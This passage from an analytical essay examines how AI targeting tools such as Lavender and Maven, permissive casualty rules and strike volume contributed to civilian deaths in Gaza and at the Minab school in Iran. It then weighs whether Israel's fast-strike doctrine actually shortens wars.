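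Such an estimate can be right for a neighbourhood overall but badly wrong for the building that a bomb hits. In a hypothetical case, phone data suggest that three quarters of the residents have left, so a model multiplies each building's usual population by a quarter and estimates that a house for 12 people holds three. But families who stay behind often move in together, so that house might hold 25 people while the next three stand empty.

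### How mistakes multiply

Target entries go out of date even when nobody makes a mistake. If 2 percent of the buildings in a target bank change use each year and nobody checks, about 18 percent of the entries are wrong after ten years. The wrong entries look the same as the others, and may even look more reliable because they have been in the bank so long.

When commanders demand more targets, the names added to meet that demand are the most likely to be wrong. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that superiors shouted "Bring us more targets", and that the army attacked people with lower scores on days without enough high-scoring targets. Suppose that, in the population of 1,000,000, a lower cut-off raises the share of fighters found from 90 to 95 percent and the share of civilians flagged from 1 to 2 percent. This adds 1,500 fighters and 9,700 civilians to the list, so 87 percent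 of the new names are civilians. The share of civilians on the whole list rises from 26 to 41 percent, which is still less than half the error rate among the new names.

The enemy can make a list less accurate by deception. A fighter who suspects that an army is tracking his phone can leave it in a neighbour's flat, and a group can park lorries outside an innocent workshop to draw attention away from its own. Suppose fighters learn enough about the program to cut the share of them that it finds from 90 to 45 percent, while it still flags 1 percent of civilians. Its list now has 13,500 fighters and 9,700 civilians, and the share of wrong names rises to 42 percent.

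Attacks can then appear to confirm the judgements behind them. If the record of deaths counts a man as a fighter because his name was on the list, the list will seem perfectly accurate whatever its real error rate. If that record becomes training data, the program will be trained on his calls and contacts as though he were a confirmed member. Something similar can happen with buildings. A second explosion at the tyre workshop suggests rockets, but gas cylinders could also have caused it.

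To avoid this circular reasoning, assessors need evidence that was not used to choose the target, such as hospital records, interviews with neighbours or a search of the ruins. It is unclear whether the Israeli army fed strike results back into Lavender in this way.

### Permitted deaths in Gaza

Many civilians die in attacks that hit the intended target. Armed forces often turn the judgement of proportionality into a maximum number of civilian deaths that an officer may accept.

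Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the Gaza war, the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant that Lavender marked. Before the war, it had not authorised any for low-ranking militants. On several occasions, it reportedly approved more than 100 civilian deaths when the target was a battalion or brigade commander. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quotes B. on one such attack, on 2 December 2023: "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians". The IDF said the bombing was aimed at Wisam Farhat, the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya Battalion.

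The New York Times reported a similar limit in December 2024. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to select or vet targets, according to Country News. Ynet reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of military targets where up to 20 civilians might die. The military also removed its daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger, according to Dawn. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* adds that the army attacked with less intelligence than in earlier conflicts.

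Removing the daily limit on expected civilian deaths may have mattered as much as raising the limit for each strike. Under a hypothetical daily limit of 100, officers could approve only five strikes expected to kill 20 civilians each before they had to stop or ask permission. Without a daily limit, the number of such strikes depends on how many targets and bombs they have.

The IDF acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but said that its methods had consistently been lawful. According to Meyer, it told The Guardian that it doesn't attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive and that it investigates exceptional incidents. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that the IDF rejects "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. The IDF did not say in any of these replies how many deaths officers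 could approve.

The limit of 20 was the most civilian deaths an officer could approve in one attack without asking a superior. Many attacks must have killed far fewer people. If the army had attacked all 37,000 people on the list and killed 20 civilians each time, 740,000 civilians would have died, about a third of Gaza's population.

The choice of place and weapon increased the harm. Abraham's sources said that the army preferred to bomb suspected militants at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. For junior militants it mostly used unguided bombs, which can bring down a whole building, because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. Under the principle of proportionality, a less important target justifies fewer civilian deaths, but the low value of these targets led planners to choose a weapon that endangered more of their neighbours.

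Gaza's health ministry reported about 15,000 Palestinian deaths in the first six weeks, a total that includes fighters. Meyer reports that most of the dead were women and children. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites the monitoring group's own count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, or at least 2,040 people in total. These figures don't distinguish people who died because someone was wrongly identified as a target from those whose deaths an officer had accepted.

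### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

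The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website.

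The American target data was out of date. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had labeled the building as military when it belonged to the base. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database, as Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports. Officials reviewed the building again in later years but did not correct the entry.

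The military still had several chances to catch the mistake. Databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to Cohen (2026) in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and look for safer ways to attack. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by Zee News in *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

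Bloomberg's sources also attributed the error partly to overreliance on Maven. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to detect old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error.

Both accounts could be true. Commanders could have ignored an alert that an entry was eight years old while relying on software to warn them if the building had become a school. If hundreds of entries carried an age alert, it would have been easy to treat it as routine. Different people may also have made the two mistakes.

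Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains the strike more simply, saying that people with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder gives AI a larger role, reporting that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That report is hard to reconcile with General Caine's description of the opening targets as planned long in advance. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) likewise asked Hegseth about "preselected lists". Whatever Claude contributed, the false entry was made years before Claude was first used in war.

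Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening attack, with over 1,000 targets in 24 hours, had left less time for checking. But assuming half an hour per target, looking at a recent satellite image of each one would take about 500 hours. Two analysts working eight-hour days could have done nearly all of this during the 30 days the United States spent moving its forces into position, although some targets were probably added late. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

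The military was also slow to learn from the attack. Within a week, the first two stages of battle damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. According to Cohen, a third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all available intelligence, had not begun by early July. An American official said the Pentagon's separate investigation replaced it, while one of Cohen's sources said the two could have run at the same time. Central Command restricted access to what the investigators had learned, which could have helped commanders still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes. In October, The Straits Times reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way.

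### Software, policy and volume

A single attack can involve a program's error, a permissive rule and an excessive workload, so asking only whether AI killed the people in Gaza and Minab is too narrow. In a hypothetical example that helps separate these factors, an army attacks 100 suspected fighters at home. Ten of them are not fighters, and each attack kills three bystanders on average.

| Change | Misidentified men killed | Bystanders killed | Total civilian deaths |
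|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 300 | 310 |
| Software makes half as many identification errors | 5 | 300 | 305 |
| Rules and weapons reduce bystander deaths to one per attack | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Half as many attacks | 5 | 150 | 155 |

Halving the software's errors saves five lives, while the stricter rules save 200. The proportions would differ in other wars, and attacks on empty rocket stores might kill almost no bystanders. But when an army bombs people in their homes, most civilian deaths probably result from decisions it would make even if its target list had no errors.

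The reported evidence from Gaza fits this pattern. Officers chose to attack junior militants at home, accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for each one, used unguided bombs and moved the cut-off for labelling someone a militant. The software contributes to civilian harm more by increasing the number of targets. Without something like Lavender, the army would have struggled to find tens of thousands of junior militants, and a rule that permits 20 civilian deaths per target leads to far fewer deaths when the list has only a few dozen names.

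In Minab, the building was misidentified because of an old database entry, and no algorithm seems to have been needed to produce the error. The bad entry led to an attack because of policy, through the bypassed warnings and the cuts to the civilian-harm teams, and the volume of targets made both easier to justify. Software contributed mainly because staff trusted it to do a check that it apparently didn't do.

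### Can better data reduce harm?

The same technology could also protect civilians. Every week, a program can compare old and new satellite images of every building in a target bank, which no human staff could do. It could also check the coordinates against lists of schools and hospitals, or block the release of any entry that nobody has verified for a year. After Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies, but did not say how many.

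Minab itself partly supports this argument. An analyst had seen the changes at the site in 2019, and linking two databases might have put the analyst's note in front of a planner. People also make mistakes for reasons that don't affect software, such as anger. B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". But the soldiers using the system still chose the cut-off and the number of deaths they would accept.

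An army could start to prove the claim by testing analysts on 200 buildings whose current use it knows, including 50 schools and clinics that once had a military purpose. It would give the buildings their old labels and mix them into a practice target bank. One group of analysts would work with the software and another without it, under the same time limit. The army could count how many of the 50 schools and clinics each group removed, and how many real military sites each group mistakenly removed.

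Results from war would be harder to interpret, because a fall in civilian deaths per strike might mean only that the force had moved to targets in empty countryside. A fair comparison would need similar targets, weapons and rules, and someone outside the targeting staff would have to identify the dead.

The total number of civilian deaths matters as well as the number per strike. If better data halves the civilian deaths per strike but also lets a force carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half, even though the force could truthfully report that each strike had become safer for civilians.

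## Whether speed wins wars

Armed forces that accept the risks of a faster chain usually hope for a shorter war. Israel has explained this hope at unusual length. In 2019 and 2020 its army adopted the *Operational Concept for Victory*, which describes how it intends to fight, and the *Momentum* plan, a multi-year programme to build a force that can fight that way. The official documents are not public, according to Samaan's *‘Decisive Victory’ and Israel’s Quest for a New Military Strategy*, so outsiders rely on speeches and on essays by officers, above all Eran Ortal, then head of the Dado Center.

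### The argument for a fast chain

Ortal was reacting to years of limited operations meant to deter Hamas and Hezbollah. In The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, he compared them to an inoculation, because each one exposed the enemy to a small dose of Israeli power and taught it that its methods worked. He wanted Israel to defeat these groups quickly instead. The case for doing so with a fast, linked chain rests on four premises:

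1. Enemies show themselves only briefly.
2. Faster processing lets an army hit more of them while they are visible.
3. Enough hits in a short time make the enemy stop functioning as a force.
4. A short war costs less than a long one.

The premise that the enemy is exposed only briefly comes from what Israeli officers call the "disappearing enemy". Rocket crews hide in towns and countryside and don't need conspicuous vehicles, but they can't hide a launch. *Turn On the Light, Extinguish the Fire* (Ortal, 2022) estimates that emptying a multi-barrelled launcher takes at least half a minute, and that mortar and anti-tank crews stay in place for at least a few minutes. Cheap radars and optical detectors can watch a wide area for launches. One that detects a launch can point a more precise sensor at the spot within seconds, and the army can then attack the crew or follow it back to its hiding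 place.

How much a faster chain helps depends on these exposure times. Suppose a group fires ten weapons, of which four are visible for half a minute, four for three minutes and two for ten minutes. An army that needs an hour to strike will hit none of them, and cutting that time to 12 minutes makes no difference. At five minutes it can hit two, and at one minute it can hit six. An army could therefore spend a lot of money on speed before the spending had any effect on rocket fire.

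The link between hits and collapse is central to Momentum's definition of victory. According to the BESA Center's *IDF's Momentum Plan Aims to Create a New Type of War Machine* (2020), victory means destroying as many enemy capabilities as possible in the shortest time and with the fewest casualties. Speed matters because the enemy replaces its losses. If it has 1,000 launchers and replaces 20 a day, an army that destroys 50 a day needs about 33 days to eliminate them. At 100 a day it needs 12.5 days, so doubling the rate cuts the time by more than half.

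The argument about cost is the easiest to accept. Heavy rocket fire shuts down much of Israel's economy, and the country depends on reservists who have to leave their jobs. But a fast chain saves money only if it shortens the war.

### Why the ground force matters

Ortal thought that intelligence and stand-off fire (weapons launched from a distance) could not stop rocket attacks by themselves. A rocket crew can stay hidden while aircraft circle overhead, but it has to move, communicate and shoot when troops approach. He therefore wanted the ground force to have its own sensors and weapons. *Decentralizing the Israel Defense Forces*, by Ortal and Yadai, proposes drone squadrons under brigades and divisions, with artillery and missiles following close behind the troops.

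Momentum had not achieved this by August 2023, when Ortal and Major General Tamir Yadai, the commander of the ground forces, wrote their essay. They described a few experimental programmes and said Israel still favoured investment in intelligence and air power. The best-known experiment was the "Ghost Unit", which combined infantry, tanks, engineers, drones and cyber specialists in one small formation.

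Some Israeli experts had doubted the plan from the start. Gabi Siboni, a reserve colonel, called it a "PR stunt" in an interview with Samaan. Samaan adds that the army had fully implemented only two of its multi-year plans in two decades. Israel's recent wars are therefore a better test of a fast air and intelligence chain than of Ortal's whole proposal.

### Gaza in 2021

In May 2021 Hamas fired about 4,300 rockets in 11 days, or roughly 390 a day, compared with 80 a day in the 2014 war. On 11 May it fired 137 rockets at Tel Aviv in under five minutes. Israel also attacked more targets per day than in 2014, but the increase was much smaller, from about 112 to 136, according to *Iron Swords*, a study from the French research institute Ifri (Férey and Néron-Bancel, 2025).

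Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, intercepted at least 90 percent of those it engaged, according to the army. Hamas nevertheless declared victory, and Ortal conceded that its rockets had succeeded in setting the strategic agenda. Israel also tried to destroy the tunnel network from the air, using a deception that failed. An officer in the air force's research branch later told Ynetnews that the operational result was "not decisive, to say the least".

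The concept did better against Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a weaker group. In August 2022 Israel killed two of the group's senior commanders within the first 24 hours of a three-day operation. But killing them quickly did not keep the group from fighting again. Nine months later, it fired 1,469 rockets at Israel in five days.

### Gaza after October 2023

Israeli aircraft began striking Gaza within about four hours of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. The air force announced that it had hit 1,200 targets in the first 24 hours. A prepared target list made this possible, but it helped little against the attackers already inside Israel, some of whom were still holding out on 9 October.

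The rocket figures partly support Ortal's view of ground troops. By the truce of 24 November, Hamas had fired about 12,000 of the more than 13,000 rockets it would fire in the first year, even though Israel had struck over 400 targets a day in the opening weeks. Rocket fire fell below ten a day during the winter, as troops advanced through northern Gaza and Khan Younis. By then Hamas had also used up much of its stock, so the advance was not the only cause of the drop.

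Férey and Néron-Bancel compared the results in October 2024 with Israel's aims and the conditions for meeting them.

| Aim or condition | Result after one year |
|---|---|
| Take the Gaza Strip and its main towns | Achieved |
| Stop Hamas firing large numbers of rockets | Achieved |
| Stop organised attacks by whole battalions | Achieved |
| Map and neutralise the tunnels | Partly achieved |
| Free the hostages | Partly achieved |
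| Bring down the Hamas government | Not achieved |
| Let residents return to the evacuated area around Gaza | Not achieved |
| Find a credible alternative to govern Gaza | Not achieved |

The military results are much better than the political ones. Israel's army estimated that it had killed about 17,000 fighters and dismantled 22 of Hamas's 24 battalions. These figures are uncertain because brigade commanders reported enemy deaths without systematic verification, and Israel's domestic security service accused the regional command of lacking rigour.

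In January 2025 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost (Tollast, *How Israel's Momentum Plan sowed the seeds of devastation*). The recruits were presumably less experienced, and Hamas had turned from organised defence to hit-and-run attacks. Israel had broken up the organised force, roughly as the concept predicted, but the movement survived.

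The ground campaign was deliberately slow. The army took almost three weeks to prepare its troops, then advanced methodically, partly because of the tunnels, the hostages and the civilians still in the area. Israeli losses were lower than planners had expected. Momentum's definition of victory requires the shortest time and the fewest casualties, but in Gaza the army accepted a longer campaign partly to protect its soldiers.

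Quick links between troops and aircraft did help. Close air support arrived in about 12 minutes on average, and aircraft could bomb within 250 metres of Israeli soldiers, down from 1,000 metres. Commanders achieved this partly by letting smaller units coordinate strikes themselves, which also increased the risk of error.

On 8 October 2023, the air force's research branch received orders to calculate the implications of conquering Gaza in two weeks. A year later the war was the longest in Israel's history, and the United States had provided more than $22 billion in support. The rapid opening strikes had not produced a short war, though this does not contradict the claim that short wars are cheaper.

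### Lebanon and Iran

The best evidence for speed comes from Lebanon. In September 2024, shortly before its ground offensive, Israel hit 1,600 targets there in 24 hours. It also killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and destroyed much of the group's arsenal. As recently as 22 August, Ortal (2024) had written for the defence publisher Janes that the Israeli army could not at the time remove Hezbollah's threat quickly.

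The campaign did more damage than many Israeli experts had expected, but Hezbollah kept firing until a ceasefire took effect on 27 November. Ortal's judgement was therefore correct if "remove" means ending the rocket fire by force. But Israel's declared aim was narrower than in Gaza. It wanted to enable residents of the north to go home, and a ceasefire with a badly weakened Hezbollah could do much to achieve that.

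The fast strikes on Hezbollah followed years of preparation. Tal Hagin, an Israeli open-source researcher, told Tollast that Israel had been gathering intelligence on Hezbollah since 2006 and had not prepared for Hamas in the same way. Israel used much the same technology in Lebanon and Gaza, so preparation may explain more of the difference between the two campaigns than the speed of the software does.

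The war with Iran in June 2025 lasted only 12 days. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities and other targets, and Iran launched missiles until the ceasefire. Iran used the pause to relocate, and a new war began in February 2026. The first campaign may have delayed Iran's programmes but did not settle the conflict, so whether it succeeded depends on its aim.

The 2026 campaign was more intense and longer. The enormous opening attack did not bring a quick end, and American forces alone struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That total doesn't show how many missiles Iran could still launch or how much of its nuclear programme was left. Many of the targets were fixed and known in advance, so the campaign is weak evidence about the value of detecting a launcher and striking it within a minute.

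### Counting targets instead of defeating the enemy

Two months before the Hamas attack, Ortal and Yadai complained that Israel had become too absorbed in metrics for finding targets and acquiring ammunition. As a result, they wrote, it seemed to have "lost sight of the concept of defeating the other side". Yadai had a stake in this argument because his ground forces competed with the air force and intelligence for money. But they made it before the war, so it was not an excuse after the fact.

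According to Férey and Néron-Bancel, the commander of Unit 8200 reportedly received the objective of killing at least 50 Hamas fighters for every victim of 7 October. With about 1,200 victims, that would mean at least 60,000 fighters. The army estimated that it had killed 17,000, supposedly nearly half of Hamas's fighters. That implies a total of about 35,000, so Israel could not have met the goal even by killing all of them.

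Planners need to count something, and the number of working rocket launchers is a more useful measure than the number of square kilometres captured. Israel's political leaders also caused much of the confusion. They promised to destroy Hamas without making clear whether they meant its armed wing or its whole political movement. The Israeli army could not have learned from better target data who should govern Gaza, and the political leaders did not announce a plan to occupy it until the summer of 2025.

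### Hiding and rebuilding

Launchers become harder to find as their number falls, so the earlier calculation, in which an army destroys 100 every day until none remain, is too optimistic. Suppose instead that the army finds and destroys 10 percent of the remaining launchers each day, while the enemy still replaces 20. The army destroys 100 on the first day, but the number of launchers eventually settles at 200, when losses equal replacements. If a faster chain raises the daily share to 20 percent, the number settles at 100, which leaves the enemy weaker but still able to fire indefinitely.

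In Gaza, Hamas had up to 600 kilometres of tunnels, with more than 5,000 access shafts. For each day the Israeli army needed to control an area above ground, it needed four or five to control the tunnels below. Early in 2024, fighters used tunnels to return to Gaza City even though its troops held the corridor that cut the territory in two. Aircraft can strike a known entrance within minutes, but that doesn't speed up searching a tunnel.

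The usual reply is that hiding also limits the enemy. A crew that is afraid to come out can't fire, and quick attacks on launchers make every launch more dangerous. Fire from Gaza fell to 26 projectiles in September 2024, which suggests that an army can suppress rocket fire without finding every fighter. But if the army leaves, the survivors can start rebuilding. This is a problem for a concept that gave taking land a smaller role, and 19FortyFive, an American defence publication, notes that Israel returned to taking territory after October 2023.

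### Bombs, interceptors and people

A faster chain also uses up munitions sooner. Suppose an air force has 20,000 guided bombs, uses two on each target and receives 50 new ones a day. At 100 targets a day, its stock lasts about 133 days and it hits roughly 13,300 targets. At 400 targets a day, the stock lasts about 27 days and it hits about 10,700, because fewer new bombs arrive in that time. The faster campaign makes sense only if the enemy collapses before the bombs run out.

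Israel had to ration weapons between fronts. Ynetnews reports that air force analysts calculated how an operation in Gaza would affect the stocks reserved for other enemies. Early in the war, the military bought munitions wherever it could, including from places one officer said he had never imagined. It seems to have saved most of its precision weapons for a possible war with Hezbollah or Iran, which would help explain why they were scarce in Gaza.

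Defence is also expensive. According to Samaan, a simple Katyusha rocket costs about $300 and an Iron Dome interceptor costs $40,000 to $50,000. A hundred rockets therefore cost about $30,000, and intercepting them all with one missile each costs $4 million to $5 million. This comparison leaves out the damage the rockets would have done, and Iron Dome does not fire at rockets that are likely to land in empty areas. Ortal proposes destroying the launcher. If it has 20 barrels and a strike destroys it after five launches, Israel could save up to 15 interceptors, which together cost at least $600,000.

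Ortal and Yadai thought the most important bottleneck was the people at headquarters in Tel Aviv who process intelligence and plan strikes, with munitions second. Israel's claimed ability to strike 3,000 targets a day in Lebanon required thousands of highly skilled staff. An army can order more bombs, but it takes years to train and replace such people.

### Did target production weaken the warning?

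Some of the same people were responsible for warning of an attack, which has led some to suggest that Israel missed the preparations for 7 October because its intelligence services were too busy producing targets. Ortal and Yadai offer some indirect support for this. They wrote in August 2023 that military intelligence had taken on much more work while keeping its old duty of early warning, and that resources were still short. But they were arguing for a shift of attention towards Iran, and did not predict a failure in Gaza.

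Férey and Néron-Bancel attribute the failure to three other causes: overconfidence in technology, underestimation of Hamas, and a chain of command that dismissed warnings. Israel already had a Hamas attack plan that closely resembled the eventual assault. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 reported that a Hamas exercise followed this plan. Female border lookouts reported increased Hamas training, and the division responsible for Gaza wrote a memo about a Hamas attack that would take 250 hostages. Superiors dismissed several of these warnings as imaginary or unrealistic.

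Intelligence staff had noticed a great deal. More analysts might not have helped if commanders still believed that Hamas mainly wanted to govern Gaza. The study does describe a more direct link between technology and the failure. Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, had promoted AI to process large amounts of data, while the services had gradually invested less in human informants. Algorithms in the central information system he had established reportedly blocked the July warning. If so, the system failed to pass on a finished report, which is a different problem from analysts lacking the time to write one.

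The claim about target production is plausible but unproven. To test it, an inquiry would need to establish how many people moved from warning work to targeting, and whether any warnings went unread as a result. The government had not appointed an official commission of inquiry when the study appeared in October 2025. The army's own investigations, summarised in February 2025, confirmed that it had overlooked warning signs.

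### When both sides are fast

Most of these wars were between a force with a very fast chain and an enemy with a much weaker one. The dangers change when both sides can find and strike targets quickly. Samaan thought the riskiest part of Israel's concept was its assumption that Israel could decide when a war would start and end, since the enemy also helps decide both.

Speed could, in theory, be dangerous because it leaves officers less time to check an alarm. Suppose a country receives 20 false alarms of an attack each year. If its officers have an hour to check each one and recognise 99 percent as false, the country will launch a mistaken attack about once every five years. If they have only five minutes and recognise 90 percent, it will launch two a year. The percentages are invented, but a country that fears losing its own launchers does have a reason to accept the shorter check.

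The same fear creates an incentive to strike first. Suppose a leader expects her country to suffer 80 units of damage in a war if it attacks first and 100 if the enemy does. Attacking makes war certain, so it reduces the expected damage only if she thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 80 percent. If a fast chain lets the first attacker destroy most of the other side's launchers, the damage she expects after attacking first might fall to 40 units. She would then have a reason to attack if she thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 40 percent, although the enemy's intentions haven't changed. Well-hidden launchers raise the threshold again, because they would survive the first strike.

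War games give some support to these concerns. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by the American research institute RAND, describes a game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The result suggests how speed could cause escalation, but players risk nothing by attacking, and a single game can't show how often real leaders would make the same mistake.

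In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The mistake did not start a war, but it shows what can happen when a crew expects an attack and has almost no time to check.

Israel made the opposite mistake the night before the Hamas attack. It detected that many Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza, which had happened before without an attack. The army discreetly raised its alert level in the air and at sea, but not on the ground, because it feared that Hamas would notice and see the change as a provocation. Senior officers had hours to consider the signal, and their concern about escalation helped leave the border exposed.

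The evidence that a fast chain makes striking first more attractive is weaker. Israel attacked first in June 2025, and Israel and the United States did so in February 2026, when a brief opportunity determined the timing. Both cases fit the idea, but the attackers were much stronger in the air and had planned for months or years, so neither case shows two equally fast sides rushing to attack because each feared the other was about to.
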